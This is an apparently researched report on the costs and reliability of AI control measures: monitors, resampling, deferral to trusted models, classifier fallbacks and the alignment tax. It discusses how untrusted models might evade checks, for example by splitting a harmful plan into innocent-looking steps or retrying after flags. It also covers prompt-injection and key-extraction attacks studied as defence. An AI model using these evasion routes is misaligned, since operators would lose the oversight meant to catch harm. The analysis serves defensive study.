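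The companies choose a fallback model that is weaker in the relevant field. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as a less cyber-capable model. Anthropic sends Fable 5's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and its offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also adjusts the safeguards to each model's abilities. Because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects, it has no fallback for biology questions. The more capable Opus 5.5 sends its flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

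The fallback model is not necessarily better behaved than the model it replaces. Anthropic ran its automated behaviour tests of Fable 5.1 with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on, using about 720 investigations per model. Falling back made the results slightly worse on several measures because the fallback models were less aligned with the company's intended standards of conduct. Anthropic notes that these models are also less able to give dangerous help. Falling back can therefore be worthwhile as protection against misuse, but it could make matters worse when the concern is the model's own intentions.

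The usefulness figures therefore carry over only partly. In misuse protection, the fallback model's weaker knowledge of virology makes it less useful to a legitimate virologist and also limits the damage a malicious one can do. A better fallback model would reduce both effects. An operator worried about the untrusted model's intentions doesn't face this conflict and should use the most capable model they still trust, so the product figures may overstate how much usefulness an operator has to give up by deferring.

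They may also understate it. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model when Fable 5 was released, and it scored within about 10 points of the restricted Fable 5 on Mercor's software tests. A model that operators trust because it is too limited to plan harm could be much further behind. The flagged work would probably be different too, because the product classifiers cover a few topics that most users never raise, while a check for harmful intentions has to cover ordinary work in every field.

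## What changes over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, so a check that is rarely wrong about a single action can still be wrong at least once in most runs. Small chances of a miss also add up over a run.

### How false alarms add up

If a check flags 1 per cent of harmless actions and its false alarms are independent, it will flag about 63 per cent of harmless runs of 100 checked steps at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

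How many runs finish depends on the response to a flag. Let f be the false alarm rate, n the number of checked steps, and u the share of false alarms that end the run. Then

share of harmless runs completed = (1 − f × u)ⁿ

If every flag ends the run, u is 1. If the software redraws each flagged step, but half of the alarms persist and end the run, u is 0.5. If it defers each flagged step to a trusted model that fails one such step in ten, and each failure ends the run, u is 0.1. With f at 1 per cent, the share of harmless runs completed is:

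| Response to a flag | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Redraw, half the alarms persist | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Defer, one step in ten fails | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Deferral does best here only because of the trusted model's assumed failure rate. If the trusted model failed half of the flagged steps, deferring would do no better than redrawing. If the software redraws first and defers only when the alarm persists, u falls to 0.05 and 95 per cent of 100-step runs finish. But a tenfold reduction in u only allows runs about ten times as long at the same completion rate.

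An operator can also reduce n by checking fewer steps. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files, search code and edit files inside the project without a check, because these actions either change nothing or leave a record that the user can review. In the Codex snapshot, only about 7 per cent of actions left the sandbox and needed review. At that rate, a 100-step run has about seven checked steps, and with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, 93 per cent of harmless runs would finish without a flag. However, the check misses any harmful action in the steps it skips.

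The calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across runs, but they can cluster in certain runs, just as they can in certain tasks. If the 1 per cent average came from flagging 10 per cent of the steps in one run out of ten, 90 per cent of runs would have no flags and the rest would have about ten each.

Vague requests may produce such runs. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich tested Claude Code's check on 128 scenarios involving jobs such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. Many of the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. The check blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in Anthropic's own test) and let through 115 of 142 dangerous ones (81 per cent). At a false alarm rate of 19.8 per cent, only 11 per cent of harmless runs with ten checked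 steps would avoid a flag.

Clustering of false alarms also affects rules that count flags. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4 per cent chance of being flagged, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries, so Claude Code's limit of three consecutive refusals would almost never stop harmless work. But if each false alarm had a 55 per cent chance of being followed by another, a figure suggested by the correlated errors of answer checkers, about 11 per cent of harmless runs with 100 checked actions would reach the limit.

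### Whether a second attempt helps

The value of u for redrawing depends on why the check flagged the action. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gives strong evidence that false alarms can persist. For each of 222 agent tasks, the researchers gave 19 models the same instruction and environment an agent would get, and asked each model to write a program that accepts valid solutions and rejects invalid ones. They then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including several valid ones for each task.

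Every model's checks were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The checks written by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, rejected 94.6 per cent of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4 per cent of valid ones. The weakest model's checks accepted 21.1 per cent of valid solutions.

Most of the false rejections came from a minority of the checks. In detailed records for nine of the models, 88 to 96 per cent of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch, GPT-6 Astra wrote checks for all 222 tasks under each of four settings. In each setting, 68 to 75 of the checks rejected every solution, and these caused 93.3 to 95.5 per cent of the false rejections.

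Redrawing would probably not help on those tasks, because the check rejected every valid solution the researchers tried. Yin and colleagues did not test redrawing, and their checks judge whole solutions instead of single steps. But if redrawing a wrongly flagged step led to another false alarm nine times out of ten, it would raise the completion rate for 100-step runs only from 37 to 40 per cent. Deferral would also fail if the trusted model's answer had to pass the same check. A person would then have to overrule or correct the check.

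One task was to submit a credit card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra's check contained a list of permitted tools that left out a read-only query the task allowed, and it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried the check on a solution of its own, but that solution did not use the query. The test also never passed, because the model had used up its budget for running code.

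Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty checks. In eight, no valid solution had ever passed. An operator could catch this problem by confirming that a check accepts at least one good solution before using it. In the other eight, the model had tested only solutions that shared the check's mistaken assumption. Catching that problem requires testing the check on solutions that differ in ways the task allows. The researchers recommend both kinds of test but have not measured how well they work.

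A redraw can also fail because the cause of the flag is still in the model's input. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, studied systems in which one agent writes a program after receiving a message from another. The message mixed useful information with an instruction the user had not authorised, and a check rejected programs that followed the instruction. Given two attempts, the system produced a working, authorised program in 0 to 9 per cent of trials when the second attempt kept the message and the rejected program in the input, compared with 25 to 85 per cent when it started again from the original task.

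The three models were small, and they always chose the most probable next word, so a retry could not succeed by chance. Starting again also lowers the success rate when the task depends on the discarded message. On such tasks, discarding the whole message gave success rates of 14.5 to 46.5 per cent, while keeping the facts that the software could confirm from trusted records raised them to between 20.5 and 63 per cent.

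Agents recover more easily when the task never needed the blocked action. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions before they take effect. In one set of tests, the system correctly blocked an unwanted action in all 2,040 cases, and the agent returned to the user's task in all but 11 after replanning once. This result is weak evidence about recovery from false alarms, where the agent usually does need the blocked action or a close substitute.

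### What defences cost in completed tasks

The AgentDojo benchmark measures how many tasks, such as banking, travel planning and office work, agents complete with and without a defence against attacks. In *CT0* (2026), agents completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks without a guard and 13 with one. The guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64. It therefore prevented three-quarters of the successful attacks but lost more than two-fifths of the completed tasks, although the sample is too small to give either figure precisely. If each task took five tool calls and a single flag made it fail, a false alarm rate of about 11 per cent per call would explain the loss.

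Defences that let the agent continue can preserve more of its usefulness. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 61 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 32 per cent with a detector, and 68 per cent with a sanitiser, which removes suspect text from what the agent reads. Since every run was under attack, these figures do not isolate the effect of false alarms. The paper also reports flaws in the benchmark, including cases where the attack overwrites information the agent needs, making the task impossible under any defence.

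*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defences on 76 tasks, with and without attacks. Without attacks, undefended agents completed 67 per cent of the tasks, agents with a classifier that looked for attacks completed 42 per cent, and agents with a filter that chose the relevant tools before they started completed 70 per cent. Both defences reduced the success rate of attacks from 46 per cent to below 8 per cent. Agents with the filter may complete more tasks than agents with the classifier because they can plan from the start with the tools they have.

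The same paper estimates how many harmless tasks would succeed with its check in place, under two responses to flagged calls. If any flagged call made the task fail, 42 per cent would succeed. If flagged calls went to review and only blocked ones made the task fail, 61 per cent would. These estimates may be too low because they assume an agent never finds another route after a block.

### Harm in one step or several

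Accidental harm adds up over many steps, as false alarms do. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in one step out of 1,000, 9.5 per cent of unchecked 100-step runs contain at least one such mistake. A check that misses 17 per cent of these mistakes, the rate at which Claude Code's check missed real dangerous actions, would reduce this to 1.7 per cent.

Deliberate harm depends on how many steps it needs. If one decisive action is enough, the check catches it at the one-step rate, here 83 per cent, however many harmless steps surround it. If the harm needs k steps and a flag on any of them would stop it, all k have to escape the check. With a miss rate of m and independent misses,

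chance of catching the harm = 1 − mᵏ

This gives 97 per cent for two steps and 99.5 per cent for three. However, misses within a run are probably not independent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force-push. The user's words stay in the session record, so the check may misread them again at every later step.

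Suppose the check always misses one harmful plan in ten and misses each step of the others 7.8 per cent of the time. The average miss rate per step is still 17 per cent, but the chance of catching a three-step plan is only 90 per cent, and further steps hardly raise it. Splitting up a harmful plan can also make each part look more innocent, which raises the miss rate per step, m.

Checks can reduce this problem by examining steps together. Claude Code's check covers the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, and it treats a chain of linked commands as one action. When an agent hands work to a second agent, the check reviews all of the second agent's actions before the results go back. A flag at that stage may come too late to prevent some harm.

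Independent misses are a disadvantage when a model needs to succeed only once and can try again after each flag. The operator can limit the total number of flags in a run, but harmless runs also collect flags. The table compares the two effects for runs with 1,000 checked steps, a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent and a miss rate of 17 per cent, assuming that all errors are independent:

| Run ends at flag number | Harmless runs that end early | Repeated harmful action gets through |
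|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 17% |
| 3 | 76% | 43% |
| 5 | 37% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 84% |
| 20 | Almost none | 98% |

No limit in the table gives good results in both columns. An operator can do better by checking what the flags have in common, because several flags for the same kind of action are stronger evidence of a problem than the same number spread across unrelated work.

Control evaluations test oversight against a model that is assumed to be working against it. On agent tasks, these evaluations have shown that both resampling and deferral can reduce successful attacks, though less work gets done. The results depend on what the model is assumed to know about the oversight.

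### Steps that cannot be undone

If the check wrongly accepts a step that the operator can reverse, a later check, a failed test or a person may still notice the error in time to repair it. Wrongly accepting an irreversible step can do more damage because it can't be repaired, so the deferral rule sets a lower threshold of suspicion for deferring such steps.

Irreversible steps also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model judged each call separately, so the figure may leave out harm that several reversible calls cause together. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where saved versions make many changes easy to undo, so the share of irreversible calls may be higher in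 other fields.

When 0.8 per cent of steps are irreversible, a 100-step run contains fewer than one such step on average, so the operator can be strict about irreversible steps. Suppose the check has a false alarm rate of 10 per cent on irreversible steps and 0.1 per cent on all others. About 83 per cent of harmless 100-step runs would then pass without a flag, compared with 37 per cent if the false alarm rate were 1 per cent on every step.

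The check needs context to recognise these steps. The command "git reset --hard" discards changes that the user has not saved to the project's history, but does little damage if there are none. Anthropic now gives the current state of the project to Claude Code's check before such a command runs. Resampling can also help if it replaces an irreversible action with a reversible one. In the old-branches example, the agent could save a copy of each branch before deleting it.

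Concentrating on a few important steps also makes better use of people. In Anthropic's experiment, people's catch rate fell as a session went on, while the automated check's stayed flat. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may have been safe but unhelpful, so the difference does not measure how well people detect danger.

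### Learning when to ask for help

If the false alarm rate is fixed, the number of deferrals grows in proportion to the number of steps. Theorists have studied whether an agent can ask for help less and less often without becoming less safe.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a sequence of T situations. In each one it either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only from the mentor. Multiplying them over all the steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

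regret = P(mentor avoids catastrophe for T steps) − P(agent avoids catastrophe for T steps)

Plaut and colleagues require both the total regret over T steps and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which is too weak here. If the risk per step shrank in proportion to 1/√T, the average would go to zero, but the total risk over T steps would approach certainty.

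In the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions goes to zero provably has a regret that approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in another. The agent cannot ask about most regions, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain.

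Two further assumptions make the goal achievable. The first, *local generalisation*, is that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. The second is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless.

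The agent's algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor's past answers, and uses these weights to choose a policy at random.
2. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep improving the weights.
3. It also asks if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

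Learning from the mentor's answers keeps the number of mistakes small. Asking about unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor recommended the same action in a similar situation. Together, these limits make the total regret go to zero, and the rate of questions also goes to zero.

The rate of questions can fall towards zero extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on that rate after T steps is roughly proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many steps when n = 1, and about four trillion times as many when n = 10. These are worst-case limits, so an agent might learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

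In the 2024 model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also do useful work and whose actions can permanently change which situations it meets later. The set of possible situations can be infinite, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help cannot tell them apart, and it cannot undo the wrong choice. By the standards of some earlier research, the agent would still count as successful after choosing wrongly, because it then does as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the original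 starting point. Under assumptions similar to those of the 2024 paper, they prove that the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help both go to zero.

The result supports having a system defer to a trusted model mainly in unfamiliar situations, provided that the measure of similarity captures what matters for safety. Deleting a branch on the user's machine and deleting one of the same name on a shared server take nearly identical commands, but only the second deletion affects colleagues. A measure based on the text of the command would treat the second as familiar after the trusted model had approved the first.

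The theory also assumes that the agent follows the algorithm. An untrusted model might not ask the mentor for help when it should, so the operator would need separate software to decide when to do so. Since regret compares the agent with the mentor, low regret guarantees only about as much useful work as the mentor could do. If the mentor is a weaker trusted model, that may be much less than the untrusted model could achieve.

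## What the extra computation costs

When flags are rare, the check uses most of the extra computation because it runs on every action, while resampling and deferral happen only after a flag.

### Cost per action

Let one draw from the untrusted model use 1 unit of compute. Let c be the compute used to check an action, t the compute the trusted model uses to do a step, and f the share of all proposed actions that the check flags (1 − Z).

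If the software redraws only flagged actions, every draw costs 1 + c, and the average number of draws is 1/(1 − f). An operator could also draw five actions every time, check them all and use the least suspicious. With deferral, the software draws and checks once, then pays t for the share f that it hands over. The costs per action, with c = 0.05 and t = 0.2, are:

| Response | Formula | 2% flagged | 50% flagged | 90% flagged |
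|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw flagged actions | (1 + c)/(1 − f) | 1.07 | 2.10 | 10.5 |
| Always draw five | 5(1 + c) | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Defer flagged actions | 1 + c + f × t | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

At a flag rate of 2 per cent, redrawing uses 0.07 units more compute than no supervision, and the first check accounts for 0.05 of that. Reducing the compute each check uses would therefore save more than lowering the flag rate. At that rate, always drawing five actions uses about five times as much compute as redrawing only after a flag. The two use the same amount only when the check flags 80 per cent of actions.

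Deferral is cheaper than redrawing when t is below (1 + c)/(1 − f), which is 1.07 here. Deferring to a weaker model usually meets this condition, but deferring to a person may not. If a draw costs 10 cents and a review takes $2 of somebody's time, t is 20. Reviewing 2 per cent of actions then adds 0.4 units per action on average, eight times the cost of the check.

The formula for redrawing also assumes that each new draw has the same chance of passing. If the check instead flags every draw on one task in 50 and nothing on the rest, the average flag rate for first draws is still 2 per cent, but redrawing without a limit would never end on the flagged tasks. With a limit of five draws, the average cost is 1.05 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 5) = 1.13 units, and those tasks still have no accepted action. Redrawing once and then deferring costs at most 1.075 units on average, whether or not the second draw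 is also flagged.

### Paying for a panel of checkers

A check that takes 5 per cent as much compute as a draw adds little. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, studied an arrangement that takes much more, in which several copies of a language model vote on each answer. They tested it on a customer service chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, that had been given a secret staff access key, using a single customer message that had tricked the chatbot into revealing the key in 20 of 100 attempts.

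In their system, n checkers each read the message and the answer, reason in writing and give a verdict, which another model call converts into yes or no. If k or more checkers disapprove, the chatbot writes a new answer and the vote starts again. Let d be the probability that one checker disapproves of an answer. The panel accepts the answer if fewer than k of the n checkers disapprove, so

P(accept) = Σ (n choose i) × dⁱ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding over i from 0 to k − 1

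Let b be the share of answers that are unsafe, and let A₁ and A₀ be the panel's acceptance probabilities for unsafe and safe answers. The acceptance rate is then Z = b × A₁ + (1 − b) × A₀, and

failure rate = b × A₁ / Z

cost per accepted answer = (1 + n × c) / Z

The paper's printed formulas mix up approval and disapproval. The versions above follow from its description of the procedure and reproduce its numerical predictions.

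To estimate the inputs, Watts and Sokol generated 50 answers and had 50 checkers judge each one. Eleven answers revealed something about the key, which gives b = 0.22. Checkers approved unsafe answers 18.4 per cent of the time and safe answers 95.3 per cent of the time. Checking an answer once took 1.41 times as much compute as writing it, because the checker wrote out its reasoning and a second model call interpreted it.

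By these figures, requiring unanimous approval from three checkers would reduce the failure rate from 22 per cent to 0.2 per cent and use 7.7 units of computation per answer. Watts and Sokol searched for the pairs of n and k that gave the lowest failure rate for the computation used. Iyengar's SPLIT addresses a similar problem for a fixed budget. Across the best pairs, the failure rate fell tenfold for every 3.5 additional units. At that rate, 41 units would reduce it to one in a trillion.

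The first estimator assumes that all unsafe answers are equally easy to spot. The second gives each of the 50 sampled answers its own approval rate, so an unsafe answer that many checkers approve is more likely to be accepted. Under the second estimator, a tenfold reduction in failures requires 13.4 units, and a failure rate of one in a trillion requires about 160.

Watts and Sokol ran one test of the whole system, with six checkers and rejection after four disapprovals. They knew that other settings used computation more efficiently, but they needed a failure rate high enough to measure in 1,000 answers. The chatbot wrote 1,137 answers before the panel had accepted 1,000, and 32 of the accepted answers were unsafe, a failure rate of 3.2 per cent. The first estimator had predicted 2.2 per cent and the second 4.2 per cent. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the test barely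 distinguishes between the two estimators.

Each accepted answer took 1.137 × (1 + 6 × 1.41) = 10.8 units, of which 9.6 went to checking. The extra checking improved safety little. The panel rejected 136 unsafe answers and accepted 32, a miss rate of 19 per cent, about the same as for a single checker. The first estimator implies a miss rate of only 8 per cent for this panel. Its predicted failure rate was closer to the observed rate than this gap suggests, because only 15 per cent of the chatbot's answers were unsafe during the test, rather than 22 per cent.

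Requiring four disapprovals out of six did reduce false alarms. The panel rejected one safe answer out of 969, whereas a single checker would have rejected about 46. But a false alarm in this system only leads to another draw and another vote, so the panel used more computation to prevent false alarms than it would have taken to handle them. With the test's share of unsafe answers, a single checker should have produced the same failure rate of about 3.2 per cent using 2.9 units.

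The forecasts of one failure in a trillion are based on 11 unsafe answers to one message. Neither estimator can account for a kind of unsafe answer that the sample doesn't contain. If one unsafe answer in 1,000 convinced every checker, adding checkers could not lower the failure rate below about 0.03 per cent. Kohli found shared errors among judges from seven model families, which suggests that such answers are a real possibility. Copies of the same model probably share more errors.

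### What safety classifiers add in products

Companies that check every request cannot spend ten times as much on checking as on answering. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimated that Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One classifier checked the user's input and the other the model's output. Both were adapted from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

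The researchers estimated the cost from 1,000 exchanges on Anthropic's chat service, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices for developers, Sonnet cost about 6.7 cents per exchange and the two classifiers 1.6 cents. Having a second model read the long inputs accounted for 97 per cent of the classifiers' cost.

The size of the checking model matters for the same reason. An earlier prototype used classifiers adapted from Sonnet itself, which by the same method would have added about 89 per cent. These figures are calculated from prices, so they only approximate the computation used.

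Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic made the check cheaper. They compared four designs, with the cost of the first set to 100:

| Design | Relative cost of checking | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if flagged | 27.8 | 0.036% |
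| Probe first, larger classifier if flagged | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last two designs check in two stages. If the first stage costs c₁ and passes a share e of the traffic to a second stage costing c₂, then

c = c₁ + e × c₂

In the third design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic to it. The check therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that. Part of the fall from 150 to 27.8 came from a newer classifier and more efficient software rather than from the two stages. These improvements alone cut the compute needed for checking to a third.

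The fourth design almost eliminates the computation needed for the first stage. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced, so no second model needs to read the text. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their probe passed on 5.5 per cent of traffic, which reduces the relative computation from 0.43 to about 0.055 and matches the eightfold reduction they report.

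Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's total overhead at roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Comparing this with the 2025 estimate of 23.7 per cent somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as the Sonnet model in that estimate, so the same check adds a smaller percentage to its cost. The fall from 100 to 3.5 in the table is a better measure of the improvement.

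The check that uses less compute doesn't appear to be less effective. When people tried to defeat the four systems, the probe system had the lowest rate of serious failures, although that rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. Saving this compute requires access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to recognise dangerous requests and answers, and a probe for a model's own harmful intentions might need a second stage that uses more compute.

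Other checks still require a lot of computation. One is safety reasoning, in which a model reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that this took up as much as 16 per cent of total computation in some launches, adding 19 per cent to the computation used for everything else. OpenAI often uses more of this reasoning when a model is new, then adjusts its policies as it learns about the risks. In fields such as biology, it uses small classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model needs to examine.

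### Rereading the conversation after a switch

The value of t is easy to underestimate when an agent has been working for hours. Before writing the next step, a model has to process the whole conversation, which may include files and the results of earlier commands. Providers avoid repeating this work by storing the processed conversation in a cache. But each model has its own cache, as Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains, so a model that takes over has to process the conversation from the beginning.

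Anthropic's prices show how much this can matter. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 costs half as much for both, which suggests that t is 0.5. But for these models, reading from the cache costs only 10 per cent of the normal input price, while writing to it costs 125 per cent, or 200 per cent if the cache lasts an hour instead of five minutes.

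Suppose that an agent has a conversation of 200,000 tokens in Fable 5's cache and that its next step is 1,000 tokens long. Ignoring the small cost of caching the new text, the prices are:

| Who writes the next step | Conversation | New text | Total | Cost in draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.25 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, conversation already cached | $0.10 | $0.025 | $0.125 | 0.5 |
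| Opus 4.8, conversation not cached | $1.25 | $0.025 | $1.275 | 5.1 |

When the trusted model must read everything afresh, t is therefore 5.1, so deferring a step costs about five times as much as redrawing it. At a flag rate of 2 per cent and c = 0.05, deferral costs an average of 1.15 units per step, compared with 1.07 for redrawing. If Fable 5's cache expires before Fable 5 resumes work, rebuilding it costs another $2.50, as much as ten ordinary steps. An operator who expects several flags in one session could keep both caches up to date or keep using the trusted model for longer.

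Anthropic spares its customers most of this cost. After one of its classifiers refuses a request, it normally applies a credit so that the customer pays for the conversation as if the fallback model had already cached it, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Developers who write their own retry software must claim the credit within five minutes, and refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5 don't qualify for it. The credit lowers the price, but the fallback model still has to process the conversation, and an operator running its own models would pay for all of that processing.

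Cheaper cache reads also increase the cost of switching models relative to staying with one. At Anthropic's current prices, reading from Fable 5.1's cache costs 2.5 per cent of the normal input price. A five-minute cache write costs the usual 125 per cent, which is 50 times as much as a read, compared with 12.5 times for Fable 5.

The customer may also pay for the refused attempt. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before any output. It has since begun charging for those flagged for biology, for the development of competing AI models, or for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measures few false alarms in these categories. It still doesn't charge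 for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the output produced so far, whatever the category.

Under these rules, legitimate users pay some of the cost of false alarms. A biologist whose harmless request sets off the classifier pays for both the refused attempt and the weaker model's answer, while a programmer whose request is flagged for cybersecurity before any output pays only for the weaker model's answer.

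Since the same conversation would probably set off the classifier again, Anthropic's software records which model took over and, for about an hour, sends later requests straight to it if the developer has set up fallback. This avoids a failed attempt at each later step, reducing the step's computation from 1 + c + t to t. If several agents share a session, only the one that received the refusal switches, so the others keep their caches and continue with the stronger model.

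### Delay

Software can draw or check several actions at the same time, so extra computation does not always mean extra waiting. Suppose an action takes 20 seconds to write and 2 seconds to check, and the check flags 2 per cent of actions. Drawing one action at a time, and redrawing only when the check flags it, takes 22/0.98 = 22.4 seconds on average, although one time in 50 it takes at least 44 seconds. Drawing five at once takes about 22 seconds, which saves less than half a second on average but uses almost five times the computation.

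Drawing actions in parallel makes more sense after a flag. The software could draw one action and, if the check flags it, draw four more together. This uses 1.05 × (1 + 0.02 × 4) = 1.13 units on average, and the wait never exceeds about 44 seconds. If the check flags all five, the software can defer. When the check flags half of all actions, drawing five from the start is easier to justify, because it halves the average wait from 44 to 22 seconds.

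An agent usually needs the result of one action before choosing the next, so these delays add up. Over 100 steps, the unchecked agent in this example would take about 33 minutes. Checking adds 200 seconds and redrawing flagged actions adds about 45, so checking accounts for most of the added delay and computation.

A panel of checkers can be run to save either time or money. Six checkers running at once take about as long as one. Running them in turn is slower, but the software can stop as soon as the result is certain. In the system that requires three approvals, answers would then need 2.5 checks on average instead of 3. The saving is small because most answers are safe, and a safe answer usually needs all three votes.

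A check can also run while the model is still writing. Anthropic's classifiers examine an answer in batches of tokens and can stop it partway through, but the user may already have seen something harmful. When Sharma and colleagues cut off answers where their classifier would have stopped them, harmful information had already appeared in 1.17 per cent of the attempts to defeat the safeguards. Coding agents can avoid this problem because a half-written command does nothing. The software can check the command as the model writes it and run it only after the check has finished.

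Falling back to another model adds the time spent on the refused attempt. If Anthropic's classifier blocks a request before any output, the user sees nothing until the fallback model begins to answer. If the classifier blocks it while the answer is being streamed, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. If the software waits for a complete answer, the fallback model starts again, and the customer still pays for the discarded partial answer.

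OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay by running its safety reasoning in the background. Users get their answers immediately, and the company can intervene later if it finds a problem. An operator could do the same with an agent's reversible actions, such as edits to files with saved versions, and make the agent wait only before actions it cannot undo.

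## Whether such oversight can compete with an unchecked model

An operator may accept the extra compute and lost usefulness that come with checks, redraws and fallbacks, but its competitors may not. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that if nobody knows how to build a safe system that is as efficient as an unsafe one, developers have to give up some efficiency to keep reliable control. The most efficient systems will then tend to come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. One careful company can't fix this, because its customers can move to a less careful rival. A safety method that reduces efficiency therefore needs coordination, such as a law that makes every developer use it. Christiano expected such laws to be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, since a country that held back its own industry could fall behind.

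He thought society would accept some loss of efficiency, but that coordination would get harder as the loss grew. The Alignment Forum's entry on the alignment tax, by markovial and Dakara, credits him with two remedies: developers and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers accept it willingly. According to the entry, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all its usefulness. The latter happens when a check flags every draw and nothing else takes over the task.

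### Where the costs fall

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computation and pay for people who rate the model's answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. Leike roughly guessed that the development cost of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and he expected a repeat to take three because his team could reuse data and code.

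*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do.

Resampling and deferral should do well on training competitiveness, because neither changes how the developer trains the untrusted model. Most of their overhead comes when the system is in use. Leike's list has no separate heading for this *runtime overhead*, the computation and waiting time that supervision adds to each task. It should have one, because a check takes computation and time even when it changes nothing.

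| Cost | Resampling | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Abandoned tasks and less useful substitutes | Weaker work on flagged tasks |
| Development | Building and testing the check | The same, plus a second model and the software to switch to it |
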